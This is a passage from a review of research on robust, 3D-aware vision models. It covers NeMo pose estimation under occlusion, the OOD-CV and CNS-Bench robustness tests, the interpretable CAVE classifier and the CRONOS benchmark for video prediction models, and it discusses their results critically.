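Here f_i is the feature vector of the photograph at location i, θ_i(m) is the vector that the mesh renders there, and β is a typical background vector. The first sum covers the locations under the rendered mesh. Its minimum works like the maximum in CompositionalNets, so a location counts as hidden if β fits f_i better than θ_i(m) does.

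Earlier systems of this kind, including those for morphable faces, compared pixels and easily got stuck at a wrong pose. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains the network to give different vectors to the background and to different points on the object, such as a car's front and rear tires. The mismatch then usually has one clear minimum. The starting pose still matters, as accuracy on unoccluded objects was 86.7% with 144 candidate starting poses, 80.4% with six and 54.9% with one.

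The main test used images of objects from all 12 PASCAL3D+ categories, with cut-out objects pasted over them. The table gives the share of estimated poses within 30 degrees of the correct pose, then the share within 10 degrees. ResNet50 is a discriminative network that chooses among ranges of angles, and StarMap detects characteristic points on the object and calculates the pose from them.

| Method | In full view | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
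|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, one per category | 87.6 / 43.9% | 73.2 / 28.1% | 58.4 / 18.6% | 43.1 / 9.9% |
| StarMap | 89.4 / 59.5% | 71.1 / 34.4% | 47.2 / 13.9% | 22.9 / 3.7% |
| NeMo, detailed meshes | 84.1 / 60.4% | 73.1 / 45.1% | 59.9 / 30.2% | 41.3 / 14.5% |
| NeMo, one box per subtype | 86.7 / 63.2% | 77.2 / 49.9% | 65.2 / 34.5% | 47.1 / 17.8% |

NeMo's advantage is much clearer at the 10-degree threshold than at 30 degrees. Under occlusion, only the versions with boxes did best on every measure, though the paper states this of NeMo in general. At the heaviest level of occlusion and the 30-degree threshold, the version with detailed meshes did slightly worse than ResNet50. The researchers suspected that simplifying the meshes had removed important parts of the shape. The method's success did not depend on an accurate 3D shape.

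The occluder competition contributed little to these results. Without it, the share of poses estimated to within 30 degrees at the heaviest occlusion level fell from 47.1% to 44.4%. The share fell to 26.9% when features from a standard pre-trained network replaced those learned contrastively.

The strongest evidence for a 3D representation comes from tests on unseen viewpoints. The researchers left side views out of the training data, much as the Basel experiments with artificial faces had left out some directions. For cars seen from the side, NeMo with boxes estimated 85.4% of poses to within 10 degrees. StarMap reached 34.2% and the ResNet50 for cars reached 11.7%. Cars were NeMo's best category, so the result may overstate the benefit for other objects, but the gap is far larger than any in the occlusion tests.

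NeMo was slow, taking about eight seconds per image on one graphics processor, and it needed a separate network for each category. Training required photographs with 3D pose labels, which are expensive to produce. In the experiments, the objects were rigid and man-made, and NeMo was given each object's category, center and size in advance. On ObjectNet3D, a second dataset, NeMo beat StarMap in 14 of 18 categories, but its pose estimates were within 30 degrees of the correct pose for only 3.7% of pens and 6.1% of slippers.

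### Later uses of the two designs

Several later projects removed some of these restrictions. In *Robust Category-Level 6D Pose Estimation with Coarse-to-Fine Rendering of Neural Features*, Ma, Wang and colleagues extended neural mesh models to estimate an object's position as well as its rotation, without a bounding box from a separate detector. *3D-Aware Visual Question Answering about Parts, Poses and Occlusions* (2023) applied these models to scenes with several objects to answer questions such as which object hides another. *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis by Synthesis* (2024) used one model for several vision tasks, in line with the Freiburg project's goal of consistent answers.

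Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined the two designs in *NOVUM*. At each location, their classifier keeps the higher of the object and background scores, but it takes the object features from a 3D model. All categories share one network, which reduced the number of parameters from NeMo's 996 million to 83 million. The pose search needed 30 steps instead of 300. Training still required 3D pose labels.

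## Testing and explaining vision models in Germany since 2022

The Johns Hopkins experiments mostly hid objects behind pasted cut-outs or left some viewpoints out of the training data. They could not show how much fog or an unusual car shape affects a model's performance compared with a tree in front of the car. Much of Kortylewski's work in Germany measures such differences, and one project aims to make the decisions of 3D classifiers explainable.

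### Real photographs with one unusual property

For *OOD-CV* (2021), Zhao, Yu and colleagues searched the web for ten categories of objects, using odd keyword pairs such as "car+hotdog". They kept photographs that differed from the training images in only one nuisance factor: the object's shape, pose or texture, its surroundings, or the weather. They also held back suitable images from PASCAL3D+ for shape and pose. The web search yielded 2,632 photographs, which took more than 650 hours to label. Kortylewski was the senior author, and the work appeared at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision.

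The table gives accuracy for classification, average precision for detection, and the share of predictions within 30 degrees of the true pose for pose estimation. AugMix is a training method that blends each photograph with heavily altered copies of itself.

| Task and model | Familiar images | Shape | Pose | Texture | Surroundings | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ResNet50 | 85.2% | 73.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 69.2% |
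| Classification, ResNet50 with AugMix | 87.6% | 73.0% | 73.3% | 82.1% | 82.6% | 75.2% |
| Detection, Faster R-CNN | 72.6% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 56.3% | 35.6% | 50.7% |
| Pose estimation, ResNet50 | 62.4% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 51.4% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

Weather lowered classification scores the most, while unfamiliar surroundings halved the detector's score. Combined factors lowered scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. The classifier's score fell 11.4 points with an unfamiliar pose and 6.5 with unfamiliar surroundings, but 24.5 with both.

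AugMix helped with texture, surroundings and weather, but not with shape and pose. The 3D model NeMo had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It estimated 51.7% of poses correctly for unfamiliar shapes, compared with 43.5% for ResNet50, but had almost no advantage in unusual weather (49.8% compared with 49.5%). Training NeMo with AugMix raised its weather score to 56.7%, and Zhao and colleagues recommended combining the two approaches.

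This supports the 3D part of Kortylewski's hypothesis only for geometric changes, and it doesn't show that ordinary networks need an explicit 3D model to handle them. AugMix changes colors and textures but cannot show a car from another angle, so there was little reason to expect it to help with pose. The synthetic faces at Basel did show new head angles, and those improved an ordinary network.

The extended version, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), added occlusion as a sixth factor.

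### From light snow to heavy snow

A photograph from the web has whatever amount of snow fell that day. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to control the amount. They started with Stable Diffusion, which turns a text description into a picture by removing noise step by step. For each class of object and each type of change, they trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, that captures the difference between a description such as "car" and "car in heavy snow". The generator's weights then become

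θ* = θ + s·θ_LoRA

where θ stands for the original weights and s sets the strength of the change. At s = 0 the car looks normal, and a larger s adds more snow. The adapter stays off during the first quarter of the steps, which largely determine the layout, so the object keeps roughly its shape and position.

The researchers did this for 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are weather conditions, such as snow, fog and sandstorms. The test has 192,168 images, which show each change at five strengths and include an unchanged version.

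A strong change can destroy the object in a picture, and a wrong answer then doesn't show a weakness in the classifier. Dünkel and colleagues therefore built a filter that compares each picture with the name of its class and with the unchanged version. On images labeled by hand, it removed 88% of the unusable pictures and 12% of the usable ones. A common filter that only checks the match with the text removed 90% of the unusable pictures and 36% of the usable ones. Removing usable pictures makes classifiers look more robust than they are, because the removed pictures tend to be the hard ones.

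The team tested more than 40 classifiers, and their ranking sometimes depended on the strength of the change. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer beat the other architectures at low strength but fell behind them at high strength. In the cartoon style, the ranking did not change with strength. The best model at one fixed strength can therefore be the wrong choice for a particular use.

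The models' errors increased gradually with snow but jumped in the cartoon style at a strength of about 1.5. The researchers suggest that classifiers may start labelling the images "comic book", an ImageNet class. If so, some of these errors are reasonable descriptions of the picture.

It is less clear how closely the generated weather matches real weather. A ResNet-50 trained on the OOD-CV categories stayed at around 95% accuracy on the generated images up to a strength of 1.5. Its accuracy then declined, but it still did better than on the real OOD-CV weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality, size and noise. If so, the earlier test overstated the effect of weather. Generated snow may also be easier for the model than real snow.

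A smaller experiment tested a diffusion classifier, a generative model that adds noise to a photograph, lets an image generator remove it under each candidate label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. On snow and cartoon images, its accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for one pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images. The gap widened as the snow and cartoon effects got stronger. The experiment covered only these two effects and about 12,000 images, and the classifier had neither explicit 3D objects nor a model of occluders. The result is still evidence that generative models are not automatically more robust, so the structure of the model must matter too.

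### Explaining a 3D classifier

The 3D classifier NOVUM, by Jesslen and colleagues, represents each class by about 1,130 points on the surface of a box, each with its own feature vector. That is far too many for a person to inspect. In *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2026), the published version of *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Pham, Jesslen and colleagues reduced them to 20 per class. Their classifier is called CAVE.

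CAVE uses an ellipsoid instead of a box. After training, the program sorts the feature vectors of each class into 20 clusters and keeps the center of each cluster as a "concept". One concept for motorbikes might respond to the front wheel and another to the seat. The score for a class is

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ fᵢ·hⱼ

where fᵢ is the image's feature vector at location i and hⱼ is the class's concept number j. Each location contributes its similarity to the best-matching concept, and the class with the highest score wins.

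Because the score is a sum over concepts, the program can calculate exactly how much each one contributed. Many other explanation methods only approximate a finished network's calculation. To show a concept in the photograph, CAVE traces its contribution back through the network to individual pixels. The standard tracing procedure lost or misplaced part of the contribution in 3D classifiers, so the researchers adapted it. The concepts have no names, so a person has to work out what each one means from the highlighted areas.

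The formula ignores where in the image a concept appears, so swapping the positions of the features of a car's wheels and windows would not change the score. The program uses the 3D shape during training, when it determines from the object's pose which surface point each image location shows. CAVE therefore benefits from 3D information without rendering and comparing anything at test time, so its results provide little evidence about analysis by synthesis.

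A useful explanation should also refer to the same part of the object in every picture. Earlier measures of this relied on parts labeled by people, but a model can classify well without using those parts. Pham and colleagues instead project the highlighted pixels onto a standard 3D model of the class, scale the concept's total weight to one, and compare the results for all pairs of images:

3D consistency = 1 − ½ × average of Σ_q |a_q − b_q|

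Here a_q and b_q are the shares of the concept's weight that fall on surface patch q in the two images. If 0.8 of the weight falls on a motorbike's front wheel and 0.2 on the fender in one image, and 0.6 falls on the front wheel and 0.4 on the rear wheel in the other, the absolute differences add up to 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the consistency is 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6. Identical placement gives 1, and no overlap gives 0.

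CAVE scored 0.40 on ordinary PASCAL3D+ images, compared with 0.20 for the best of the other classifiers designed to be interpretable and 0.28 for the best outside explanation of NOVUM. On OOD-CV, the corresponding scores were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.15. Under occlusion, CAVE scored 0.23, barely ahead of ProtoPNet, an older classifier, at 0.21. In some pictures of bicycles taken from extreme angles, the concept for the front wheel also responded to the rear wheel.

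The measure suits CAVE, whose training ties features to points on a surface. It also penalizes every method when two photographs show opposite sides of an object, since they share almost no visible surface. But CAVE also led on measures based on human labels. Its concepts covered about 80% of the object, compared with 56% for the next best method. All these measures are automatic, and none shows whether the explanations help a person notice that the classifier is about to make a mistake.

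The next table compares accuracy. The models in the last two rows were trained with correct 3D poses, while the regular version of CAVE uses poses estimated by a separate network, Orient-Anything, so it needs no pose labels.

| Classifier | PASCAL3D+ | ImageNet3D | Occluded PASCAL3D+ | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 98.4% | 83.3% | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 97.4% | 74.0% | 60.5% | 71.2% |
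| TesNet | 97.6% | 77.9% | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| PIP-Net | 95.7% | 51.0% | 68.6% | 60.0% |
| MGProto | 97.2% | 64.2% | 73.8% | 72.3% |
| CAVE | 99.0% | 84.6% | 76.8% | 80.3% |
| CAVE, correct poses | 99.4% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| NOVUM, correct poses | 99.5% | 88.3% | 81.7% | 81.3% |

Interpretability cost almost nothing here. With correct poses, CAVE matched NOVUM on three datasets and beat it on OOD-CV, using about 98% fewer vectors.

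CAVE's lead over the other interpretable classifiers is harder to judge. The paper reports a lead of around 10% under occlusion, but the difference from MGProto is three points. CAVE also used images of 640 × 800 pixels, while at least four of the five competitors used 224 × 224, about a tenth as many pixels, so some of its advantage may come from the higher resolution.

CAVE still failed often in difficult conditions. With 60–80% of the object hidden, it classified 52.7% of images correctly, and only 21.4% of bus images. On OOD-CV, unfamiliar poses were the hardest of the five factors, with 72.8% of images classified correctly. That is surprising for a 3D-aware classifier, although unfamiliar poses make up only 8% of the test images and CAVE again did especially badly on buses.

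### Predicting what happens next

CRONOS changes one factor at a time to test AI models that continue a video. Researchers increasingly see these models as a route to "world models", which predict how a scene will develop and could help a robot plan. Begiristain and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts a ball's fall well from one camera position also does so from another.

The researchers rendered 2,025 videos with Unreal Engine, a game engine. In each, an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind something and reappears. For falls and collisions, they combined five scenes, five objects, three appearances and four viewpoints. Each combination has three versions with different physical properties, such as the mass of the moving object, because nobody can tell from one picture how heavy a ball is. They compare a generated video with all three versions and score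 it by the best match.

The models received either the first frame or a clip of five frames, plus a text describing the event. Each resulting video was scored on five measures: background stability, similarity of motion to the reference videos, stability of the objects' appearance, stability of their 3D shape, and physical plausibility. To judge plausibility, another AI model answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object hit the ground, and a video could pass with at most one unexpected answer. A video counted as successful only if it passed all five measures and no object vanished.

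| Model | Input | Background stability | Appearance stability | Physical plausibility | Successful videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | One frame | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 36% |
| Cosmos3-Super | Five frames | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 30% |
| Cosmos2.5, 2B | Five frames | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 23% |
| Wan2.2 | One frame | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 20% |
| Cosmos2.5, 14B | Five frames | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 14% |
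| MAGI-1 | Five frames | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 1% |

The success rate is strict because a video must pass every test. A model that passed each of five independent tests 80% of the time would pass all of them only 33% of the time. Cosmos3-Super rarely got the physical event wrong, but 45–55% of its fall and collision videos failed on appearance, for instance because an object's look changed during the video. A model with a 30% success rate may therefore get the physical event right in more than 30% of its videos.

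The researchers set the pass marks using human ratings of 540 videos. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for how well the event unfolded was below 2 for every model rated except Wan2.2, which got 2.68. The newest models came out too late to be rated.

To measure consistency, Begiristain and colleagues calculated how much video quality varied when only one factor changed, relative to the variation between repeated attempts at the same video. Changes in color and similar features usually mattered least. Changes in viewpoint caused large variation in every model, even though the physical event was the same. MiniMax-H3, the most successful model, was also the most consistent when the object or its appearance changed, but it was highly sensitive to viewpoint and scene.

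The viewpoint result fits Kortylewski's hypothesis, since a model that represented the scene in 3D should predict it about equally well from any camera position. But some viewpoints may be harder to score, because several of the measures depend on other networks that find and reconstruct the objects. CRONOS also includes no generator built around explicit 3D objects, so it shows a weakness but does not test whether such a generator would fix it.

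The study left out closed commercial systems such as Veo, Sora and Kling, so the 36% applies only to open models. Begiristain and colleagues say they excluded these systems for reproducibility, and note that some open models outperform proprietary ones on common physics tests. They cite, among other studies, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026), from INSAIT and Google DeepMind, which uses videos of real experiments.

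### Scale without explicit 3D structure

The main alternative to Kortylewski's approach is to train larger ordinary models on more data. CRONOS includes one direct comparison of model size. With five input frames, the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 had a success rate of 23%, and the 14-billion-parameter version had a rate of 14%. With one input frame, the rates were 12% and 8%.

Most of the decline came from less stable backgrounds. Physical plausibility hardly changed, and people rated the larger model's motion slightly higher, so it probably did not model physics any worse. The comparison covers only one model family and one increase in size. The newer Cosmos3-Super did much better, but its architecture and training data also changed. These results are evidence against relying on parameter count alone, but they don't show what better data and training can do.

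The CNS-Bench results for image classification are more favorable to larger models. Dünkel and colleagues measured each network's loss of accuracy relative to AlexNet's, so 1 means an equal loss and lower is better. The small version of the transformer DeiT3 scored 0.747 and the large version 0.574, but the largest version was no better, at 0.582. Larger models were also more accurate on unchanged images, which explains part of the gain.

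Training made at least as much difference as size. A standard transformer trained on the labels of ImageNet's 1,000 classes scored 0.926, where lower is better. Pretraining it on a much larger labeled collection improved the score to 0.722. Training on the smaller collection with DINO, a self-supervised method that learns from images without labels, gave a score of 0.636. None of these networks has an explicit 3D representation. However, CNS-Bench changes only style and weather and deliberately preserves the object's shape. In the OOD-CV tests, NeMo had little advantage over an ordinary network when style or weather changed.

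CAVE gets its poses from Orient-Anything, a network that Zehan Wang and others published in 2025. It learned from rendered 3D models to estimate which way an object in a photograph is facing, including objects from datasets it was not trained on. Pham and colleagues found that 93.9% of its estimates of the horizontal viewing angle were within 30 degrees of the correct value on PASCAL3D+, which has 12 categories. On ImageNet3D, which has 189 usable categories, only 48.1% were. Many errors involved symmetrical objects such as tables, whose front is hard to define.

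A general-purpose network can thus learn a lot about orientation from data made with 3D models, but it remains unreliable across a wide range of objects. CAVE's accuracy on ImageNet3D fell surprisingly little with the poor pose estimates, from 88.5% with correct poses to 84.6%, which suggests that classification needs only a rough estimate of an object's 3D pose.

None of the four projects compared a large pretrained network with a 3D-aware one on unfamiliar shapes and poses. Pham and colleagues built all the classifiers in their comparison on ResNet-50, a network from 2015. The OOD-CV pose tests compared NeMo with a ResNet-50 that was trained from scratch because there was no large dataset of 3D poses for pretraining.
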